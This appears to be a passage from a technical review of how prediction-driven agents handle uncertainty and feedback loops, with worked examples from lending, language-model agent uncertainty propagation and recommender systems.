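The researchers also tried an older approach, which puts a range around each pedestrian's predicted path and widens the ranges after a wrong prediction. The robot using this approach took 25 to 27 seconds and collided in every version. It often stopped because of wrong predictions about people far from its route. Adjusting the decision directly avoids this, because a wrong prediction counts only if it leads to a loss.

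In a stock-trading simulation, the method kept yearly losses to the chosen limit of 25% whether the forecasts were good or bad, but it does not guarantee any level of profit.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

A language-model agent often makes several decisions in a row, and it can treat a guess from one step as a fact in the next. Suppose a lending agent reads an applicant's income from a smudged payslip, and is equally likely to read it as $4,000 or $2,500 a month. It would approve the loan at $4,000 and decline it at $2,500. Once it has written down $4,000, it approves every time. Checking only the last step would show no uncertainty, even though rerunning the whole task would reverse the decision half the time.

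Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of step t into the two parts in this example:

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) + Σ I(y_t ; y_i | y_(i+1), …, y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the task, y_t is the decision at step t, and the sum runs over the earlier steps i. H is entropy, which is zero if the agent always makes the same decision and grows as its possible decisions become more varied. The first term is the step's own uncertainty, given everything before it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces uncertainty about this one, so the sum is the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the payslip example, the last step's own uncertainty is zero and its inherited uncertainty is one bit, the same as a coin toss.

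Calculating the inherited part of the uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially. UProp samples paths instead, by default running the agent through the task ten times. At each step, the agent generates ten possible decisions and continues from one of them. The more the others differ from the one it chose, the more uncertainty the step passes on. UProp compares the decisions as text, so it can miss large differences between numbers that look similar, such as "$2,500" and "$25,000".

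Duan and colleagues tested how well UProp's uncertainty predicted failure, using five language models that are now well behind the best. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a failed task gets a higher uncertainty than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.50. UProp averaged 0.77 on tasks in a Linux operating system, against 0.75 for the best method that ignores inheritance, and 0.63 against 0.59 on questions that need several look-ups. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUC by four to seven points on the Linux tasks. So inheritance is real, but UProp's estimate of it predicts failure fairly weakly.

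UProp can show that the agent may be wrong, but not what else might be true. A later step that receives "$4,000, 60% confident" doesn't know that the alternative was $2,500. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have the agent pass on a list of candidate answers instead. Each candidate has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. Each also has a string of numbers from the language model's internal state, which preserves more detail than the weight does. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In one version, the rule is

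new w_i ∝ w_i × exp(ρ_i)

where ρ_i is the network's estimate of how strongly the evidence favours candidate i. If the weights were 60% for $4,000 and 40% for $2,500, and a bank statement has a ρ of 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second, they become 25% and 75%. The agent can now change its mind without going back to the payslip.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two small language models on four sets of questions. One part of the system saw private evidence and passed its candidate answers to another part, which received new public evidence. LProp was the best of five methods at flagging wrong answers in all eight combinations of model and question set, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.85, and it also gave the best answers. On average, it used 71% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) than UProp because it doesn't have to run the task repeatedly.

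The comparison somewhat favours LProp because it trains on labelled examples of the same kind of question. LProp also needs the language model's internal state, so a lender that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it. Neither paper tested an agent that calls a predictive model as a tool, in which case the score would be the first uncertain step. Even a good estimate of uncertainty helps only if the agent takes it into account, and whether language models do so is a separate question.

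### Deferring, discounting and blocking

*Deferral* means passing a case to someone else. The classic rule, which the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1970, sets a fixed penalty for not deciding. As described in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the agent acts only if its highest predicted probability is above a threshold that depends on this penalty.

If a lender loses $600 by approving an applicant who defaults and $100 by declining one who would have repaid, then at a default risk of p, approving has an expected cost of 600p dollars and declining has one of 100(1 − p). If a reviewer who is always right costs $60 per file, the agent should approve below 10%, decline above 40% and send the files in between to the reviewer. Approving and declining have the same expected cost, about $86, at a default risk of 14.3%. At any other risk, one of them costs less, so a review that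 costs more than $86 is never worthwhile.

Real reviewers make mistakes. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) work through a case in which the language model GPT-4 checked 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. It caught only seven of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one valid plan. Checking is worthwhile only if avoiding seven failures is worth more than running 100 checks and losing one good plan.

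A less obvious weakness of Chow's rule is that it depends only on the predicted probability, not on how much evidence supports it. It defers an applicant with a score of 13% even if the lender has thousands of similar cases and knows the risk exactly, and it approves one with a score of 3% even if the training data included no similar applicants.

Model-based reinforcement learning has a remedy for this. There, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. A planner tends to seek out actions that the model wrongly thinks are wonderful, so developers often train several models and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

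adjusted reward = predicted reward − weight × disagreement

If five credit models all return 12%, there is no penalty for disagreement, and the loan keeps its expected profit of $16. If they return 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 2.8 points, worth about $20 a loan. With a penalty weight of 1, the adjusted profit is −$4 and the agent declines the loan. The choice of weight is a judgement. Models trained on the same flawed data may also all give the same wrong answer, so the penalty would miss the error.

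*Decision calibration* makes the model responsible for the agent's sums. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require that the average loss an agent calculates from the predictions equals the average loss it really suffers:

average of ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂)) = average of ℓ(y, δ(p̂))

Here p̂ is the prediction, δ(p̂) is the action the agent takes on it, ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and y is the real outcome. The condition must hold for every loss function and decision rule in an agreed set. An agent whose own loss function is in the set then knows in advance how much it will lose, and can't do better by using another agent's decision rule.

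The idea is most useful when there are many possible outcomes, such as different skin diseases. Ordinary calibration would then have to hold for every combination of probabilities, and the data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Decision calibration needs far less data if agents choose between a limited number of actions. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it can still take an impractical amount of computation, even with only two actions.

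The most ambitious proposal would block dangerous actions by any AI system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. All the theories fit the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. Listening to the most worried member would be safe but might block everything. Their compromise weights each theory's warning by its plausibility. The predictor finds the theory with the highest value of

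P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

and blocks the action if that theory's probability of harm is above a set limit.

Here is an example with three theories:

| Plausibility | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% |

The average chance of harm is 8.7%, so an agent that relied on the average would go ahead under a 10% limit. The cautious predictor uses the second theory's 20% and blocks the action.

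If the third theory is right, though, the real chance of harm is 60%, three times the predictor's figure. The theorem covers this only in the long run, after enough independent observations from a fixed source have made the true theory so plausible that the predictor's figure can't be too low. Bengio and colleagues don't give a general formula for how many observations that takes. Their approach also needs a list of theories that includes the true one from the start, a definition of harm, and enough computing power to weigh all the theories. Blocking would be most valuable against new kinds of danger, but the guarantee is weakest there because the agent has few observations of them.

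### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these guarantees hold on average across all cases, but an agent acts only on the cases it selects. A standard prediction range can be wrong for 1% of cases overall, with those errors clustered among the cases that look most attractive. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which researchers picked the compounds that such ranges marked as active, and more than 30% of the picks were wrong.

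One answer is to define the error rate over the cases the agent acts on, as Messoudi and Mansar did when they counted harmful messages among those the agent allowed. The guarantee then holds for those cases as a whole, but a lender with a 10% default rate among approved borrowers may still have a 25% rate among the self-employed ones. The lender could test each group separately if each had enough loans. Those tests wouldn't provide guarantees for individual borrowers, and Zhao and colleagues caution that guarantees about single decisions are usually impossible with machine learning alone.

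The guarantees also lapse when the population changes. Brom and Weigang chose a cutoff for Jev on English text that should have given 95% accuracy, but it reached that level in only 8 of 51 versions in other languages. Ordinary typing errors also invalidated guarantees that had held on clean text. Retesting the cutoff in every period helped when conditions drifted, but this requires a steady supply of fresh outcomes. Conformal decision theory keeps its guarantee under any drift, but that guarantee covers only a long-run average.

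Sometimes the agent itself causes the change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by loosening the cutoff in small steps from a completely safe starting point. A new cutoff is acceptable if

observed loss + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ α

The last term on the left is an allowance for how people might react. Suppose a lender can let no more than 5% of applicants receive a loan and default on it. From existing data, it estimates that moving the cutoff from 8% to 9% would give a rate of 3%. With a sampling margin of one point and a τ of 0.5, the total is 4.5%, and the lender can go ahead. A jump to 11% might come to 3.4% + 1% + 1.5%, or 5.9%, which is over the limit. The lender moves to 9%, collects new data and tries again. With high probability, it stays within the limit at every step.

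The lender has to choose a τ larger than people's true sensitivity to the cutoff, but it usually doesn't know that sensitivity. Missing repayment data is a bigger difficulty. The method uses data from the current cutoff to evaluate each looser one, so the lender needs to know whether people it now declines would have repaid. At the safe starting point, the lender declines everybody and has no repayment data. The method accounts for people's reactions to the model but not for selective labels, because it assumes that repayment outcomes are known even for people who were declined.

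Other researchers have worked on missing outcomes directly. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) points out that an agent using conformal decision theory must eventually observe the truth about its predictions. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for an agent that picks a few options and needs at least one to succeed. The agent sees results only for the options it picked but reaches its target success rate on average, whatever the outcomes are. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a similar problem for systems that can answer "I don't know".

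Missing outcomes are less of a problem for a lender that only wants to limit defaults, because a declined applicant can't default and the lender therefore knows its loss on every decision. It doesn't know how much profit it gave up by declining people. Conformal decision theory offers some protection against permanent overcaution, since a lender with too few defaults automatically raises its cutoff and starts lending to people it used to decline.

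### The price of caution

A lender that declines everyone above 8% out of caution gives up $30 on each applicant with a true risk of 10%. If it caps its overall default rate, it may turn away people who are individually worth lending to. No statistical method can determine what the cap should be. A lender content to profit on average could do without one, while a hospital might reasonably want a strict limit whatever the average benefit.

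Another drawback of penalizing uncertainty is that declining unfamiliar applicants can make the uncertainty permanent. Pacchiano and colleagues instead designed an optimistic lending algorithm that approves some applicants because its predictions about them are uncertain.

Both approaches respond to the same uncertainty, and the better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what the agent would learn from it. If the unfamiliar group of 1,000 really defaults at 18%, a trial of 100 loans would lose about $2,600, but the lender could use the result for every later applicant of that kind. Small-scale optimism is worthwhile in that case. It would be a bad policy for a robot in a crowd, or for any action whose worst outcome is irreversible.

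## Does retraining correct errors or entrench them? Evidence from credit

A lender needs trial loans only if ordinary retraining can't find its mistakes. Credit is the clearest place to check whether retraining can do this, because a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it declines would have repaid, and it may wait months or years to learn whether the others repay. A hospital, by contrast, usually learns whether a patient lived, whatever its software recommended.

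The wait alone can cost a lender money. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans that the US online lender LendingClub made in 2013, then tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, by which time the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but they underestimated the risk of default. If the odds of default rose by the same proportion for everybody, a borrower whose predicted risk was 12% had an actual risk of about 18%.

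Shifting all the scores by a single constant on the log-odds scale removed most of the error. But that constant was calculated from the outcomes of the 2016 loans, which nobody knew when LendingClub was deciding whether to make those loans. It is also unclear from the data why defaults rose.

Retraining would have corrected this error eventually, because LendingClub had approved all of these loans and could see what happened to them. Errors about rejected applicants are harder to correct, because the lender can't see how their loans would have turned out.

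### A test set of random loans

Lenders can find out how well a model handles rejected applicants only by lending to them. Few do this, and fewer share the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one that did, Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Three of the five researchers worked there at the time.

The data cover 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected ones, and 1,967 whom Monedo approved at random. The files are unusually detailed, with 2,409 features per applicant. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. By that definition, 39% of loans to accepted applicants went bad, compared with 66% of loans to those approved at random.

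These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of Monedo's rejections were correct. It historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and the random sample is typical, about 78% of the people it rejected would have defaulted. The model was clearly useful, but more than one in five rejected applicants would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues studied retraining in a simulation, where they could see every outcome. In each of 500 rounds, a lender scored a new batch of applicants, approved the safest, saw whether they repaid, and retrained its model on everybody it had accepted so far. The model improved because it had more data each time, but it never performed as well as a model trained on all applicants, including the rejected ones. The applicants the retrained model rated safest had a default rate about six percentage points higher than those the other model rated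 safest.

Retraining probably corrects some errors but leaves others that more of the same data doesn't fix.

The simulated lender also overestimated how well its model worked. When it tested the model on accepted applicants, it expected about 1.4% of its best applicants to default. On a representative sample, the figure was 21%. The test included only people whom earlier versions of the model had picked as safe, so most of the difficult cases were missing.

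The error was smaller with Monedo's real data, but still substantial. Tests on accepted applicants typically gave an AUC that was off by 0.12 from the model's true value of about 0.80. Their estimates of the default rate among approved applicants were off by 3.6 percentage points.

### Correcting the test

Kozodoi and colleagues propose a simple repair for the test. The lender simulates an outcome for each rejected applicant, using the applicant's old score as the probability of default, so someone with a score of 30% defaults in about 30% of draws. It then tests the new model on accepted and rejected applicants together, repeats the draws many times, and averages the results.

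Suppose a new model would approve 40 people from the test data. The lender accepted 30 of them in the past, and three defaulted. It rejected the other 10, whose old scores put their average chance of default at 30%. A test on only the accepted applicants gives a default rate of 3/30, or 10%. If the rejected applicants' missing outcomes are made up from their old scores, they add three expected defaults, and the rate becomes (3 + 3)/40, or 15%.

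Leaving rejected applicants out of the test of a new model requires a worse assumption about them than using the old model's scores does, even though the lender has reason to distrust the old model. In the simulations, the corrected test beat the ordinary one even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the old scores. On Monedo's data, it cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01, and the error in the default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The corrected test needs a sample of accepted and rejected applicants from the same period, in realistic proportions.

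### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

A lender can also try to correct the training data with *reject inference*, a set of methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid and use the estimates when fitting the model. Credit researchers have argued about it for decades. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes one camp that attributes any benefit to chance and another that considers it good practice with moderate gains.

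The argument has lasted partly because most researchers had only accepted applicants to test on, which Kozodoi and colleagues show is misleading. Their random sample allowed a proper comparison. These are some of the methods they tried, with the default rate averaged over policies that approve between 20% and 40% of applicants:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among approved |
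|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label them with the lender's own model and a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the wider population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine methods in the full comparison had a better average rank than ignoring rejected applicants. Assuming that all of those applicants would default was by far the worst method, as expected if a fifth of them would have repaid.

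The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, performed best. It first discards rejected applicants who look very different from accepted ones, since the model has too little data on people like them, and those who look almost the same, since they add no new information. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, marking more as defaults than as repayments. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the corrected test shows no further improvement.

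The method would prevent about 18 defaults per 1,000 approved loans. This is useful, but in the simulation the method recovered only about a quarter of the loss from missing outcomes. Labelling more rejected applicants made the data more representative but the predictions worse, because many of the labels were wrong. Gains were larger for lenders that accept few applicants.

### The value of a better test

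Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that correcting the test is worth much more than correcting the training data. The main figure they report is a profit gain of about 8% from using the corrected test to decide what share of applicants to accept.

I𝗍 is a calculation, not something that appeared in Monedo's accounts.

The researchers assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on US statistics. They also assumed that a lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Under these assumptions, they estimated a gain of $2.97 per loan for self-learning and $29.27 for the corrected test.

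The $29.27 figure is 7.8% of a $375 loan, so the "eight percent" seems to be a share of the money lent, not of profit. The same paper reports a largest possible gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or only about $21 on an average loan. I would not rely on the exact number, but the ranking looks sound, because the largest gain from self-learning was 2.07 cents per dollar.

In automated lending, a misleading test can do more harm than a slightly worse model, which loses a little money on each loan, because the test can lead the lender to choose the wrong cutoff for every applicant. An agent that adjusts its own cutoff to maximise profit, using repayment data from people it accepted, would see low default rates and keep loosening the cutoff.

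### Why more data may not settle the question

A deeper problem with reject inference is that the same records can fit very different default rates among rejected applicants. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer approves 600, and 10% of them default. If the officer chose among them arbitrarily, about 10% of the other 400 would have defaulted too. If the officer noticed warning signs that never went into the file, the rate might be 40%. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so having ten times as many would not help tell the cases apart.

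Statisticians have a possible way out, called a *shadow variable*. This is a fact about applicants that helps predict repayment but played no part in the lender's decision, once repayment and the rest of the file are taken into account. Say that 80% of people who repay have some characteristic, and 30% of people who default have it. If 65% of the rejected applicants have it, their default rate d must satisfy

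0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.3 × d = 0.65

so d is 30%. The lender has worked out how rejected applicants would have behaved without lending to any of them.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for such a variable in a published study of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The reanalysis reproduced the original results exactly, then found no usable shadow variable, either there or in a second, much larger dataset. (Like Monedo and LendingClub, the bank did not use a language-model agent.)

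Bücker argues that this was bound to happen because lenders want to use every characteristic that predicts default. If a characteristic predicts default well, it is probably already in the scoring model, so it influenced who got a loan and the calculation above is invalid. A characteristic the lender left out probably predicts very little, so the method still works in theory but the estimate is extremely imprecise. Standard checks can also hide the problem, because the range of possibilities they can reliably examine grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size.

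Full automation helps with part of this, because Monedo's software decided from recorded features and no officer had private information. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the Heckman model, a classic correction for private information, outperformed self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scoring model's decisions. A language-model agent could bring the problem back if something in an applicant's covering letter influenced its decision and the lender didn't keep the letter.

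But a strict cutoff leaves no accepted applicants with the same files as the rejected ones, so the lender still has to extrapolate from accepted applicants to rejected ones.

### Lending to people the model would reject

Random approval avoids all of these assumptions. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested it on three real datasets with two machine-learning methods. The simulated lender approved a fraction of the applicants it would otherwise have rejected and observed whether they repaid, a practice called *exploration*. Exploration rates of 2% to 5% were enough to show how severe the feedback loop was.

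They also found that a lender guided by accuracy, the usual measure of success, would wrongly choose not to explore at all, even though exploring improves the quality of its rejections.

In a made-up example, a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5% default. The model predicted that all 6,000 would repay, so it was 95% accurate. The lender then approves 200 of the 4,000 it would have rejected, and 180 of them repay. The model had predicted that all 200 would default, so its accuracy on known outcomes falls to 92.3%. A manager who watches only accuracy would cancel the experiment. But the group's 10% default rate is below the 14.3% cutoff, so at a profit of $30 per applicant, the lender could have earned about $114,000 by approving the other 3,800.

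*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), found that accuracy fell slightly as the lender retrained. Accuracy on accepted applicants is therefore a poor guide to whether retraining corrects errors, whether it rises or falls. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which tests a new form of reject inference on a large real dataset, reports a similar trade-off between standard accuracy and performance on rejected applicants.

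Exploring at 2% to 5% can't be nearly free for every lender, although Scarone and Baeza-Yates describe its cost as near zero. Two-thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad. On the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, the 1,967 loans would have lost an average of about $80 each, or roughly $158,000 in total. Loans to rejected applicants alone would have lost even more per loan. The cost depends on how far rejected applicants are from the cutoff, which a lender may not know until it explores.

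### Choosing whom to explore

The obvious way to save money is to explore only where the decision is close. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, compared five strategies on synthetic loan data covering ten quarters:

- *No exploration.* The lender follows the model.
- *Random exploration.* It approves a random selection of applicants from an uncertain band between clear acceptance and clear rejection.
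- *Weighted exploration.* It favours applicants in the band who have a higher predicted chance of repayment.
- *Uncertainty-aware exploration.* It chooses at random among applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the cutoff.
- *Counterfactual utility.* It makes no trial loans, but trains the model on the estimated value of the loans it didn't make as well as the actual value of those it did.

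The uncertainty-aware strategy can treat two applicants with the same score differently. With a cutoff at 14.3%, an applicant with a predicted risk of 16%, give or take three points, is a candidate for a trial loan. An applicant at 16%, give or take one point, isn't, because the whole range is above the cutoff. The strategy therefore directs trial loans towards groups that lenders have little data on because they excluded them in the past.

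When the simulated data were biased against one group, counterfactual utility reduced the gap between groups the most, with little or no loss of profit. The three kinds of exploration performed much like no exploration. This may be because the simulated lender began with a quarter in which it saw every applicant's outcome, so it was never missing the data that exploration is supposed to provide.

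It is also hard to tell why counterfactual utility performed best, because the paper's definition penalises the lender for refusing somebody who would have repaid, while its training formula, as printed, rewards that refusal. The paper presents the strategies as illustrations, not as methods ready for use.

Time is another obstacle. In an earlier simulation that Lee and colleagues cite, policies with some randomness did not overtake a fixed rule until the fiftieth step. If each step were one quarter, that would take more than twelve years.

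When a random draw decides loans, two people with identical files might get different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that this could violate European non-discrimination law in some circumstances, and they call for more legal work. Customers may also dislike having their loan decided at random, even if the policy helps people like them on average.

Some lenders may be able to recover outcomes without making new loans, for instance by obtaining records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Which records they choose then matters a lot. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes, and calculated how uncertain this left a model's largest errors. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty, while recovering the same number by priority removed a median of 61%.

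The priority rule favours cases whose hidden outcome could plausibly go either way, would greatly change the measured loss, and is cheap to obtain. The method requires an assumed limit on how much hidden cases can differ from observed ones. If their odds of default can be between half and twice those of similar observed borrowers, a 12% observed default rate implies a hidden rate between 6% and 21%. That range includes rates well above and well below the 14.3% cutoff, so even a fairly strong assumption may not settle the lending decision.

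### What a loan does to the borrower

The discussion so far has assumed that a lender's decisions don't change the applicants, but a loan can build a credit record or ruin one. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues proposed a simple model of this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls by more after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same.

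With a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150, the average change for a borrower whose chance of default is p is

75 × (1 − p) − 150 × p = 75 − 225p

The average borrower's credit score rises if the default risk, p, is below one-third. At a 12% risk, the average borrower gains 48 points. At 40%, the average borrower loses 15. A rule that makes a lender approve more people from a disadvantaged group can therefore lower that group's average score if enough of the added borrowers have a risk above one-third.

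A lender with a 14.3% cutoff is far from that danger. Between 14.3% and 33.3%, a loan loses the lender money on average but improves the borrower's score. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether lending to some of these borrowers could also benefit the lender once their scores have changed.

The cutoff that maximizes a lender's profit on one loan can be too strict when repayment leads to a second. An applicant at that cutoff, with a 14.3% risk of default, earns the lender nothing on average on the first loan. Suppose that repaying cuts an applicant's risk on the next loan to 8%, and that the lender refuses a second loan after a default. The second loan is then worth $44 to the lender and has an 85.7% chance of happening, so approving the first loan is worth about $38. Counting both loans, the lender should approve anyone with a risk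 below about 19%.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 500,000 applicants. They used real score distributions and repayment rates for Black and white Americans, but made assumptions about how scores would change. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. They compared policies that gave different weights to fairness, defined as reducing the rejection rate of the group that fared worst.

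| Score rise after repayment | Smallest fairness weight worth using | Cutoff for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cutoff that maximised immediate profit was about 655. For any fairness weight below the one in the table, some fairer policy did at least as well for both the lender and the applicants, and better for one of them. The cutoff for white applicants barely changed.

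The finding depends on the definition of fairness. When the researchers instead required similar rejection rates in the two groups, the policy also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more on them than it gained elsewhere, so ignoring fairness gave it the best later results. The comparison also leaves out losses on the first round of extra loans, because it counts only what happens after scores change. And the policies set different cutoffs for different racial groups, which lending law may forbid.

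Whether a retrained model looks better can depend on how the lender measures it. In one version of the study, credit scores fell after a default and could never rise. Approving more Black applicants led to more defaults and made the group less creditworthy. The lender still improved on a measure based on accuracy, because more of its later rejections were correct, but not on one based on the profit and loss from actual loans.

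### Scores that cause defaults

These changes in scores are all assumed, but *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) measured an effect on real borrowers. When people apply for credit, each lender inquiry can lower their score. One scoring rule counts inquiries within 14 days as a single inquiry. Two people with the same credit report can therefore have different scores because one took slightly longer to shop around.

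Duarte and Fonseca compared people just on either side of the 14-day limit and found that an extra counted inquiry lowered scores by an average of five points. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over the next two years among people with past credit problems, a large effect for such a small change in score. In the latter group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

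This gives a first idea of how strong the feedback in lending is, which the theory of performative prediction does not specify. In the earlier loan example, each extra point of predicted risk caused half a point of real risk, and retraining raised the default rate from 10% to 20%. If the effect were 0.13 points instead, the rate would settle at about 11.5%. This conversion is rough and 13% is a minimum, but the result suggests that the feedback is negligible for most safe borrowers and significant for people already in trouble, who are also nearest to a lender's cutoff.

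Whether a scoring company would want to remove the effect depends on how it measures success. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company aiming for accurate forecasts would try to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one aiming to separate defaulters from everyone else would not, because each default that a low score causes makes the score look better at telling the two groups apart.

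## Does fast feedback help? Evidence from recommender systems

A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. A *recommender system*, the software that chooses which films, songs or products to show each user, can record within seconds whether the user clicked. If a lender's errors persist because outcomes arrive late or never, a recommender system should be much better at correcting its own.

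Recommenders are also probably the longest-running case of software acting on its own predictions at large scale. A model predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, the system shows the items with the highest predictions, and the clicks become training data for the next model. No person reviews the individual decisions. Netflix has worked on its recommender for about 20 years. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of viewing to the recommender, in a half-year when subscribers watched 97 billion hours.

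### Exposure bias

A user who hasn't clicked on a film may not want it or may never have seen it on the screen. *Exposure bias* is the error that comes from confusing the two.

Suppose two films are equally good, and 10% of the people who see either one on their homepage click on it. In the first week, the site happens to show film A 5,200 times and film B 4,800 times, so A gets about 520 clicks and B about 480. A system that ranks films by total clicks will put A first. If it then shows only A in the second week, 10,000 times, the totals become about 1,520 and 480, and A looks about three times as popular as B.

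Dividing clicks by showings fixes this, since both films then come out at 10%, but it doesn't correct for bad luck. Suppose the site has shown each film only 100 times, and A got 12 clicks while B got 8, which is about the gap that chance alone would produce. If the site then shows only A, after 10,000 more showings A's measured rate will have settled near 10%, but B's will still be 8% because nobody sees it any more. A lender that stops lending to a group after an unlucky run of defaults likewise gets no new data to correct its estimate.

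### Two early simulations

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user picked one new item per round, based partly on taste and partly on the item's place in the list. An item in second place had to appeal to a user about 1.7 times as much as the one in first place to be picked over it. They compared four ordinary algorithms with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true tastes.

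They then paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, and measured how many items the two had in common. When the algorithms trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When the algorithms retrained every round, the overlap kept growing past that level, with no extra benefit to users. The users who benefited least tended to be the ones whose choices had converged most. Since users' tastes were fixed, the growing overlap can't have come from their tastes becoming more alike.

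*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes the opposite, that recommendations change tastes. For about half of the items in the paper's simulation, clicking slightly increased the user's interest in that item and not clicking reduced it. With every system except random recommendation, the user's strongest interests and the system's choices quickly narrowed to the same five items.

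A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn from clicks, which suggests that a better model won't solve the problem. Random exploration usually slowed the narrowing, but it could also speed it up by helping the system find the items that reinforced interest most. A steady supply of new items was a more dependable remedy, because the system never had to show any one item too often.

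The result follows largely from the assumption about clicks, and a user who gets bored with repetition would behave differently. It's hard to tell from platform data which assumption is right because, as Pagan and colleagues point out, a recommendation affects recorded viewing time whether or not it affects the viewer's interests.

### Two simulated years of shopping and music

Later simulations start from real behaviour. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 US customers. The first six months were real data, and the next 24 were simulated. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items, but the simulation chose the items. Customers picked from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the *adoption rate*,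 and otherwise from a mixture of popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items. The recommender retrained every month.

The researchers compared seven recommenders, from a simple list of bestsellers to neural networks, at six adoption rates from 0% to 100%. They measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one item. Two of the neural networks, LightGCN and NeuMF, behaved very differently as adoption rose from 0% to 100%:

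| Change after 24 months | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each customer's purchases | −11% | −35% |
| Diversity of all customers' purchases together | −28% | Little change |
| Overlap between customers | +110% | −33% |

At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, and sales of everything else stopped. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, increased sales across the whole range. With most of the others, diversity increased for each customer but decreased for the market as a whole. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar had found the same pattern in a field experiment with an online retailer, as Barlacchi and colleagues note.

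"More diversity for each customer" needs careful interpretation, because the individual measure covers only the items that a customer has bought. A customer who buys coffee eight times and two other items once each has a Gini coefficient of 0.47, while one who buys only coffee and vitamins, five times each, has a coefficient of 0 and counts as more diverse.

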